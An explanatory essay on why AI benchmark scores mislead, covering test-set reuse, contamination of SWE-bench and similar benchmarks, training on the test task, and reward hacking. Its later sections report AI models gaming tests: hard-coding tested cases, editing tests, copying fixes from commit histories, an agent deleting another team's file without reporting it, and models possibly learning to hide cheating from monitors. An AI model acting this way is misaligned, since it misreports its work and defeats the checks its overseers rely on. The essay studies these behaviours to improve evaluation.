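This kind of bias is easy to produce. Suppose someone who knows none of the answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions fills in 100 answer sheets at random. The scores will cluster around 50%. The guesser reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average to about 52%, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the 100 sheets. The resulting sheet will score about 64%, though the guesser would still get about 50% on new questions. Each score gave the guesser a little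 information about the answer key, and the vote combined it.

A benchmark score can become misleading without anyone at a lab intending it. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an analyst who wants to explain blood pressure from hundreds of facts about people's diets. The analyst keeps the foods that correlate with blood pressure, fits a model to them and runs a standard test of the fit. Because the analyst used the same data to choose the foods, the test can show a strong relationship even if none exists. A research team makes a similar mistake when it keeps every change that raised a benchmark score, combines the changes and reports the combined score on the same benchmark.

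*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst-case overfitting is less severe when each question has many possible answers. Random guesses then reveal less about the answer key. This protects ImageNet a good deal, since it has 1,000 categories, but does little for a multiple-choice exam with four options.

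### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning their models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for almost a decade, and had good reason to worry that the scores had become less reliable. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took new photographs from the same sources, 10,000 for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, followed the original instructions for labelling them, and ran old and new models on them.

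Every model did worse, losing 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. Even under the contest's rule, which allows five guesses per image, it lost 6 points, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

The order of the models barely changed, however. The Toronto network that won in 2012 was 64th on the old ImageNet test and 64th on the new one. Across all the models, a straight line described the relation between old and new accuracy well:

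$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

If recent models owed their higher scores to years of tuning on the old photographs, much of their lead should have disappeared on new ones, giving a slope below 1. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. Researchers had probably done even more tuning on CIFAR-10, which takes less compute to use, yet its slope was 1.7.

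Recht and colleagues think most of the drop came from slightly harder photographs. They had asked at least ten online workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given object, and recorded how many workers chose each picture. When they built a test from the most frequently chosen pictures, models did 2 points better than on the original. When they matched the original test's selection frequencies as closely as they could, models did 12 points worse. All the pictures were correctly labelled and came from the same collection. A change in selection that few readers of a paper would have noticed therefore moved scores by 14 points.

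Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed one kind of overfitting. If tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the slope would look the same. An equal inflation would not affect the choice between models, though. The test ranked models reliably when their scores were far apart but poorly when they were close, as the calculation with ability and error would predict. For example, the top ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth rose to first, but only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one.

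Reusing test data has also caused little overfitting outside image recognition. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied over a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants can check their progress repeatedly against one set of data. Overfitting from this reuse typically came to less than one percentage point of accuracy.

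Mania and colleagues give a convincing reason why the damage was so small. The formulas count every candidate as a new chance to get lucky, but real models tend to make the same mistakes. If two models agree on nearly every picture, they are lucky or unlucky together, and testing both hardly increases the risk. ImageNet models agreed much more than their accuracy alone would imply. By accounting for this similarity, the researchers could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models. People also use scores much less than the guesser with 100 answer sheets. Many researchers just check whether a new idea beats the previous best and drop it if it doesn't, which reveals little about the test.

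### Why benchmarks drove progress anyway

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of several of these studies, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away, but they put them on the internet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the standard complaints, including that competition encourages gaming. He says benchmarks worked anyway because researchers needed them only to rank models, and the ranking on ImageNet also held on many other datasets.

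The best evidence for this is an experiment with a dataset called ImageNot. Its makers used noisy material from the web and tried to make it differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. So a researcher who chose the best design on ImageNet would also have chosen well for quite different pictures, even though the accuracy figure was wrong.

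This helps a lab, which often has to decide only which of two methods is better. It helps much less when someone wants to know whether a model is good enough for a job, since that depends on the score itself. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts Hardt's argument for models trained on the same data and compared across related tasks. It adds that comparisons between models and people probably do not carry over in the same way.

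### Models that prepare for the test differently

ImageNet met the condition about training data almost automatically, but language models are not trained on the same examples. One model may have been trained on far more exam questions than another, and Hardt compares the result to a weaker student who "crammed better for the test".

The effect is large enough to mislead labs. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied newer language models that seemed to outperform older ones on MMLU when trained with the same amount of computation. The advantage vanished when the researchers adjusted for how much each model had been trained on that kind of task. A lab that copied the newer models' training methods to get more ability from the same computation would have been copying their training on the test task.

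Rankings have also become less dependable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that language model benchmarks contradict each other about which model is better, even when they test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, which makes the rankings largely agree across benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets a similar result by another method. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, but the rankings became much more similar after the researchers used RL to adapt each model to the task.

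Rankings of language models remain somewhat stable when the test changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions of six benchmarks. Most models scored lower, but their order stayed largely the same, much as it had with the new ImageNet photographs. This is a weaker check than the ImageNet one, because a reworded question still tests the same thing, and a model trained on exam questions keeps its advantage. The order can change when models have seen the actual test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that removing the marks for leaked questions altered some rankings.

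Whether a lab can rely on Hardt's reassurance depends on what it is comparing. If it trains two network designs on identical data, it is in much the same position as the ImageNet researchers, and the better scorer is probably the better design. If it compares two mixtures of training data, the ranking is unreliable because one mixture may win by containing more text that looks like the test. Giving both models the same extra training before the test would help to reveal this. But that measures how well a model could do with practice, and customers will use the model as it is, so the method is better suited to choosing a pretrained model than to deciding whether to release one.

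RL makes the problem harder. Recht and colleagues suggest that overfitting on ImageNet may have stayed mild partly because researchers could only choose among models that the usual training methods produce from one fixed training set. A lab that uses RL has no fixed training set. Whenever a benchmark score is disappointing, the lab can add environments that exercise the same kind of task and check the score again. This can raise the score even if no test question enters training. The score would rise whether the lab had taught the model a useful skill it lacked or only how to do well on one type of test.

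Wang found that language models with similar scores tend to pass and fail the same questions. This similarity probably still limits the purely statistical overfitting that comes from running a test many times, so repeated testing is less of a risk for labs than training models with the test in mind. The ImageNet replication gives good reason not to worry much about repeated testing, but it could not have detected the effect of training for the test, because all of its models had trained for the same one.

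### Rewarding people for the score

A score can also mislead a lab through its effect on the staff, even if the test is accurate and the model doesn't cheat. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for the measurable duties, the employee will spend more time on them and less on the rest. Paying teachers by their pupils' test results, for example, may raise those results but lead teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

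Suppose that an engineer at a lab has 40 hours a week to divide between a coding benchmark and something that nobody measures, such as getting the model to ask a sensible question when a request is vague. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the hours for each, and suppose that each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that the total value to users is

$$V = \sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}.$$

An even split gives $V \approx 8.9$, half of it from the part that the benchmark measures. If promotion depends on the benchmark, the engineer may put all 40 hours into that part. It then rises from 4.5 to 6.3, a gain of about 40%, but the total falls to 6.3, a loss of about 30%. The gain is real, so even a test with no error would show the lab the gain and not the loss.

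Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, with no bonus even for work it can measure well. This assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will divide it sensibly if no task is favored, which seems true of many researchers. It also assumes that the duties compete for time. If better coding also made the model better at handling vague requests, rewarding coding would do less harm to that other skill.

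Pressure to raise benchmark scores can arise even in a lab that has never paid a bonus for them, because teams also compete for computing power, to have their changes included in the next model, and for credit when it comes out. A team that can point to a three-point gain has an easier case to make than one that says the model has become more pleasant to work with.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work so that measurable and unmeasurable duties fall to different people. The employer can then reward the first group by results without tempting the second to neglect its duties. A lab could make one team responsible for the coding benchmark and another for how the model handles vague requests. But both teams are changing the same model, and someone will eventually have to choose between a version that codes better and one that asks better questions. If only the coding team has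 a score to show, dividing the work won't solve the problem unless the lab also gives someone the authority to choose the version with the lower score.

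## How test questions and test-like tasks enter training

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if the model was trained on the test questions or on very similar ones. Contamination means that test questions or answers are in the model's training data, or that the model can find them during the test. Labs often contaminate their data by accident because they collect text from much of the web. They also deliberately write practice tasks that resemble a benchmark, often for good reasons. Accidental copies are fairly easy to find, because a lab can search its training data for text from the test. The same search can miss practice tasks, which may share no text with the test.

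### Copies of test questions on the web

People post benchmark questions in papers, code repositories and forum threads, and a lab that collects those pages collects the questions too. Some benchmark makers add a unique run of characters, called a canary string, to their files so that labs can recognise and delete any document containing it. This doesn't catch questions that somebody has copied without the string.

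Labs therefore also search for the questions themselves. Suppose a test asks how long a train takes to cover 180 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour. A search for identical runs of words will find copies of this question, and a search that tolerates small changes will also find a version with 240 kilometres. Neither will find a question about a barge that has to reach the end of a canal before dark, although a model that learns to solve that question has learned to solve the original. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts that AI agents take, cites research in which paraphrased test items escaped string matching, and other work that traced contamination to datasets derived from benchmarks.

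A lab has to compare meanings to find the barge question. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combined exact matching, near-duplicate search and a comparison of meaning to check 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, about five million pairs. It compared the tasks' instructions with the test questions but left out the reference answers, so it could have missed a training task that teaches the same solution in a different setting. A pretraining collection is vastly larger, and checking it this carefully would take far more work.

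There is also no clear point at which two similar questions count as the same question. A strict reviewer might delete every problem about constant speed from the training data, but then the model would lose practice at a skill people want it to have.

Outsiders cannot search a lab's training data, so they have to infer contamination from a model's results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks. They found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to pretraining data and on those least similar. The gap could be a sign of contamination, but problems that resemble a lot of public code may simply be easier. A cleaner method is to date every problem, as LiveCodeBench does, and test a model only on problems that appeared after its training data ended. This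 rules out copies of the question, but the training data may still contain an older problem with the same solution.

### SWE-bench Verified and public code

Training data can contain a benchmark's answers even if it doesn't contain the benchmark. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose maintainers have published their own fixes. A lab that trains on a recent copy of one of these projects, the website-building toolkit Django, is likely to train on the corrected code for many of the Django tasks, even if it has removed every trace of SWE-bench. Labs have good reason to include this code because carefully maintained public projects are useful material for learning to program.

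OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and keeping the sound ones. It wanted the scores for assessing risk as well as for product launches. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "medium" risk level for autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous abilities.

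Eighteen months later, the company stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

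OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the 82 faulty ones would be 16.4% of the total. A model that solved every task as described, and never guessed a hidden requirement, would then score about 84%.

These faults make contamination matter more. In one task, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A model that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails, so having memorized the published fix, which includes the name, can help more than programming skill.

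The faulty tasks can also reveal when a model is relying on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. Memory could therefore account for a gain of that size, but this does not show that the six-month gain came from memory, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

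### Getting a model to recite the answer

OpenAI then looked for direct evidence that three models had memorized tasks: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the description, published fix and tests for each task, and had it question the three models over 15 turns, adapting its approach. A second model rated how much task-specific information their answers contained. OpenAI also checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

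The published examples vary in strength. Gemini received only a task's identification number and produced the faulty line, the corrected line and their positions in the file, which is hard to explain unless it had memorised the fix. Claude recited a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package. It had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but this is only weak evidence that it had memorised the solution. The fix was to delete those lines, so they are still in the code that any model receives at the start of the test, and GPT-5's question had already included the information that the fix stopped an automatic conversion.

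Probing can miss a fix that a model read during training and benefits from but cannot recite, and it can flag a fix that the model would have worked out anyway. OpenAI writes that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but it does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite or how each model's score would change without them. OpenAI's evidence is therefore too weak to support its conclusion that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming. It does support the narrower conclusion that the doubtful tasks could easily explain a difference of a few points between two leading models.

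The two problems bias assessments under the Preparedness Framework in opposite directions. Contamination makes a model look more autonomous than it is, which could lead to unnecessary caution. Tests that reject correct fixes understate a model's ability, so a lab that relies on them could miss a dangerous capability.

Epoch AI has also changed its assessment. An earlier Epoch AI review called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. In September 2026, Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* labelled the benchmark "Flawed" but still quoted the old estimate of 5–10%. The 82 faulty tasks alone make up more than 10% of the benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced a programme of benchmark reviews to give people who rely on scores one consistent source on test quality. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its findings without labels for the individual tasks. With those labels, any lab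 could calculate a second score on the sound tasks alone.

### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that other labs switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built. OpenAI had probed models for contamination and found fewer and milder signs of it on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

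The new benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, still drew on public code. When OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score on it in April 2026, it added a note, quoted by Ganhotra, that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, covering both benchmarks. Meanwhile, frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit that estimated about 30% of tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. Both reviews separated tests that are too lenient, and so pass incomplete work, from faults that can make a good solution fail, such as over-strict tests and misleading instructions. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that a model can pass a task with the second kind of fault only through outside knowledge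 or a lucky guess.

| | AI agents, with a researcher's final judgement | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Broken mainly because the tests are too lenient | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Broken in other ways | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest score without luck or outside knowledge | 76.7% | 75.3% |

The best score of 80.3% is four or five points above these limits, or about 26 to 37 tasks. The model could have memorized solutions in training, or it could have guessed what a project's maintainers wanted, since a task that reviewers call broken may still be possible to pass. Some models may also have found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit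 histories.

### Answers within reach during the test

A commit history is the record of every change to a project's code. To set up a coding task, a tester resets the files to their state before a fix, but the history may still contain the fix and later changes. A model with ordinary programming tools can display the fix with a command or two. If it also has internet access, it can find the fix on the project's website.

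This kind of contamination is the easiest to prevent. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all repository history after the date of the bug report. A lab that has not done this can search the record of a model's actions for the command or web page that revealed the answer. These precautions work well on coding tasks, where the model needs only the files it is given, but badly on tests of web search. A tester can block sites known to carry the answers, but not pages published later.

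Sealing the computer also has no effect on what the model learned earlier. GPT-5.2 would still have known about `edit_only`.

### Practice on the same kind of question

A lab that wants a higher score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, can have a model write a hundred thousand new problems of the same kind and train on those. Searching the training data for copies of the test questions would not reveal this, and neither would testing the model on a fresh set of questions, like the one researchers made for ImageNet.

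Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task. The term also covers less deliberate practices. Some developers mix questions and answers into their pretraining text. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by trying alternatives and comparing their benchmark results, which can favour text that resembles the test even if nobody writes practice questions.

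To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in pretraining and $r$ is the score from random guessing. Below the threshold $c$, models only guess. $N$ is 1 for models from after November 2023, when developers had begun to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is $\theta$, the newer models' average advantage at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

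The researchers then gave every model the same additional training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, and the newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks. The researchers also reproduced the original gap by giving task training to only some of the older models. Those models moved ahead of the other older models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and giving all of them the same training closed that gap too.

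The newer models could in principle have led because they had memorised test questions, so the researchers ran three benchmarks in two formats. In the format MMLU uses, the model sees four lettered options and picks one. In the other, the model sees no options, and the researchers compute the probability it assigns to the text of each answer as a continuation of the question.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, lettered options | Gap, no options shown | Gap, lettered options after equal training |
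|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college subjects) | 7 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 12 points | 0 points | 1 point |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 11 points | 1 point | 1 point |

A model that had memorised an answer should have some advantage however the tester presents the question. But the newer models had an advantage only when they saw lettered options. They had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not know noticeably more.

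After the extra training, accuracy still rose with computation and followed it more closely than before, so the training did not hide real differences by pushing every model to the same score. The pattern also held for 36 models with instruction or chat training, but the results come from models from 2024 and earlier.

There are good reasons not to call any of this cheating, because no test question enters the training data and a model that can answer questions is more useful than one that can only continue text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not forbid this, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

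It still misleads anyone who compares models. Before the equal training, every Pythia model scored no better than chance, and Qwen 1.5 looked clearly superior. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 performed about equally well for the same amount of computation. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of computation shrank by a factor of six.

How much this matters depends on what the model practised. Few people need an assistant that is good at choosing between four lettered options, but many would like one that can solve multi-step mathematics problems. For them, the gain on GSM8K is real even if older models could have achieved it with the same practice.

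### RL environments modelled on evals

Reinforcement learning lets a lab train models for a benchmark much more directly. In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start the lab Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that such training might explain why models did so well on difficult evals yet had so little economic effect. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

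Sutskever argues that labs hardly have to choose their training material in pretraining, because they take all the text they can get. In RL, somebody has to decide which tasks to build, and the possibilities are endless. He had heard that every company has teams that only produce new environments. These teams want good scores when the model comes out, so they ask what training would help with the evals. He thinks this happens "inadvertently". Patel joked that the human researchers are the ones doing the real reward hacking. Sutskever's argument is that if models also generalise poorly from the tasks they practise to other tasks, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness.

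Sutskever compares two programming students. One practises competition problems for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agree that the second will have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, only more so, because labs gather every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them.

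The comparison is convincing about how to read a score. If two students get the same result, the one who needed less practice probably has more general ability, and an employer should take that into account. The comparison is much less useful for judging whether practice is a waste of time. The student who practiced for 10,000 hours is surely a better programmer than before, and an employer who could not hire the other student would value that improvement. Patel suggests that pretraining may itself amount to 10,000 hours of practice, on tasks that nobody had to select.

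He also gives the obvious reply to the whole argument, which is that if training on competition problems does not teach a model good judgement about a real codebase, the lab can add environments that do. Practising many tasks is a legitimate way to become good at many tasks, but whether it is enough depends on how far each gain transfers to other tasks.

Suppose that people want help with 1,000 kinds of work, that public benchmarks cover 20 of them, and that a lab builds one environment for each of those 20. Each environment adds 10 points to its own kind of work and $t$ points to every other kind. The average gains are then

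$$\text{benchmarks: } 10 + 19t \qquad\qquad \text{all work: } 0.2 + 19.98t.$$

If nothing transfers ($t = 0$), benchmark scores rise by 10 points and performance across all work rises by 0.2. With $t = 0.5$, they rise by 19.5 and 10.2 points. The benchmark gain nearly doubles, while the gain across all work grows about fiftyfold. A lab that sees only a large rise in its benchmark scores cannot tell whether it has built something widely useful. If $t$ is zero, the lab can still follow Patel's advice and build 1,000 environments. That would be expensive but possible for a rich company, except for tasks where nobody can write a reliable grader.

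Neither Sutskever nor Patel measures $t$. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly measure it for ordinary training on examples. The multiple-choice questions used to prepare models for MMLU also closed the gap on ARC and HellaSwag, so the practice carried over to other subjects. But the newer models' advantage disappeared when the researchers asked the same questions without the lettered options. This is the sort of narrow learning that Sutskever describes. RL may well differ, because a model that solves long problems by trial and error could pick up habits, such as checking its work, that help with almost any task.

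Some evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the labs. Epoch AI's newsletter reported in October that models had become much better at spotting mistakes in IKEA furniture assembly, a task few teams are likely to have built a training environment for. Better training on images could explain the improvement without any transfer from RL. The newsletter also puts yearly revenue at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, so the weak economic effect that puzzled Sutskever is now less obvious. However, revenue doesn't show how well models do a particular job.

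A lab can estimate how well training in its own environments transfers better than any outsider can, because it knows which environments its teams modelled on which evals. It can hide some evals from the people who build environments, then compare gains on those evals with gains on public ones. Privately written tests, which OpenAI now favours, make this easier because their questions are not on the web. They protect against a lab's own staff only while the people building environments do not know what the tests contain.

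## How models score without doing the task

A model that has neither seen the test in advance nor practised for it can still score by reward hacking, which means satisfying the grader without doing the task. This works because graders usually check for a sign of success that a program can recognise, such as a passing test or a file in the right place. A weak model can often produce that sign only by doing the work, but a more capable one may find another way.

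Suppose a programmer asks for a function that determines whether a year is a leap year, and the tests check 1900, 2023 and 2024. A model can write code that returns the expected answers for only these three years. The code passes every test but is useless for 2028. A grader that only runs the tests gives it the same mark as a correct solution.

CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found similar cases when it searched its old test records. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by removing checks from the code or adding special handling for the tested cases. On a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular security flaw to bring down a server, but it overloaded the server with random data instead. The five SWE-bench tasks added only one percentage point to o4-mini's score, and CAISI considers successful cheating relatively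 rare on most of its benchmarks, though failed attempts were much more common.

### Tasks that no honest answer can pass

Cheating is hard to count on an ordinary benchmark because a fake pass looks like a real one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) addressed this by making the tasks impossible. The researchers took coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values. They told the models being tested to follow the description, so a model could pass only by violating it. They discarded any altered SWE-bench test that the original fix could pass, which left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version.

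The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten tries. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. They had strict instructions to leave the tests alone and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On LiveCodeBench's self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Subtracting these rates from a model's ordinary score would be a mistake, because most ordinary tasks have an honest solution, and a model that finds it has no need to cheat. Whether cheating would raise the score also depends on the method. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which would not raise their scores on the real SWE-bench Verified because its software restores the original tests before grading. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods, including code that recognises the test case, some of which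 could work on an ordinary benchmark.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating in some cases. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strict ones, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest version told the models to "pass all tests", so some of this cheating might have been an attempt to obey. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers left that phrase out. The wording did not significantly affect scores on the original tasks, so a lab that looked only at those scores would not have noticed the drop in cheating.

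Strict wording helped less on the longer SWE-bench tasks, where it lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version only from 66% to 54%. Letting the models end the attempt by asking for human help worked better. GPT-5's rate dropped to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### Cheating rates in newer models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, covers newer models. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also had a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker's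 results therefore distinguish Grok 4.7 from the Claude models, but the order of the models with the lowest rates could easily be due to chance.

A lab can treat a high cheating rate as a reason to examine a model's benchmark results before believing them, but it cannot use the rate to correct them. This is partly because Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes behaviour that would not raise a benchmark score. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. A customer should worry about such behaviour, but it has little to do with whether a pass on a coding test is genuine. Opportunities to cheat also vary from test to test, so Grok 4.7's rate does not mean that half of its passes elsewhere are fake.

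A low cheating rate can mean that a model cheats less or that it cheats in ways the testers miss. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, cheated often and fairly openly. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. There is no evidence that such evasion explains Astra's 0.8% rate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes detection more reliable by planting known shortcuts in terminal and coding tasks, so that a program can identify when a model takes one. The program can still miss shortcuts that nobody planted.

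### How cheating can reverse a comparison

Suppose a lab tests two models on 500 tasks. Model A passes 70% and model B passes 74%, but A cheats in 2% of its runs and B in 10%, and every cheated run counts as a pass.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 350 (70%) | 370 (74%) |
| Passed by cheating | 10 (2%) | 50 (10%) |
| Passed by doing the work | 340 (68%) | 320 (64%) |

B leads the table by four points but completes 20 fewer tasks. If $S$ is a model's pass rate and $c$ is the share of all runs that it passes by cheating, the share of tasks it really does is $S - c$. B therefore does less real work than A whenever

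$$c_B - c_A > S_B - S_A.$$

Here the difference in cheating is 8 points and the lead is 4. Running the tasks again would not help, since B would probably cheat again.

Cursor makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares scores on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after Cursor removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access, which could let a model find a published fix and copy it. Composer 2.5 fell from 79.2% to 71.6%, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting only fell from 76.3% to 76.1%, which put it ahead of Cursor's model. The result is more credible because it makes the company's own product look worse. Jain counts copying a published fix as reward hacking, although some of the drop could come from losing honest uses of the internet.

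### Graders that teach cheating

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing a task, whether it solved the task or fooled the grader. If one of eight attempts solves the task, two fool the grader and five fail, the training algorithm gives the three passes equal weight, so the cheated attempts together count twice as much as the honest solution. When a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, training makes only the cheated attempts more likely, and hard tasks are often where a lab most wants to see progress.

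The model may then cheat on benchmarks whose graders have similar weaknesses, especially if a team modelled the training environment on one of those benchmarks. Its scores go up, and the lab may conclude that the environment taught a useful skill and build more like it. Learning to cheat during training can also lead to more serious misbehaviour, as it did for models in Anthropic research from August 2026 that Faisal cites.

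Training can probably reduce cheating as well. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found no such trend in cybersecurity tests of newer models. AISI concludes that the rate depends substantially on how a lab trains its model, though every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. The large differences in Gray Swan's results fit this explanation.

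A lab can discourage cheating during training by giving cheated attempts no reward, but this works only as well as the lab can detect them. Undetected cheating still gets full marks, so training favours whatever kind the lab misses. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, since penalties could teach the model to hide its intentions.

### What the remedies cost

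The most direct remedy is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks, because tests help a programmer see what the code should do. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised the test cases.

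A compromise is to show some tests and hide others. A hidden test for 2028 would catch the fake leap-year function. But someone has to write the hidden tests, and tests that demand details missing from the description will reject correct solutions, as happened in SWE-bench Verified. Hidden tests may also catch less cheating than hoped. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they improved detection only minimally, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases.

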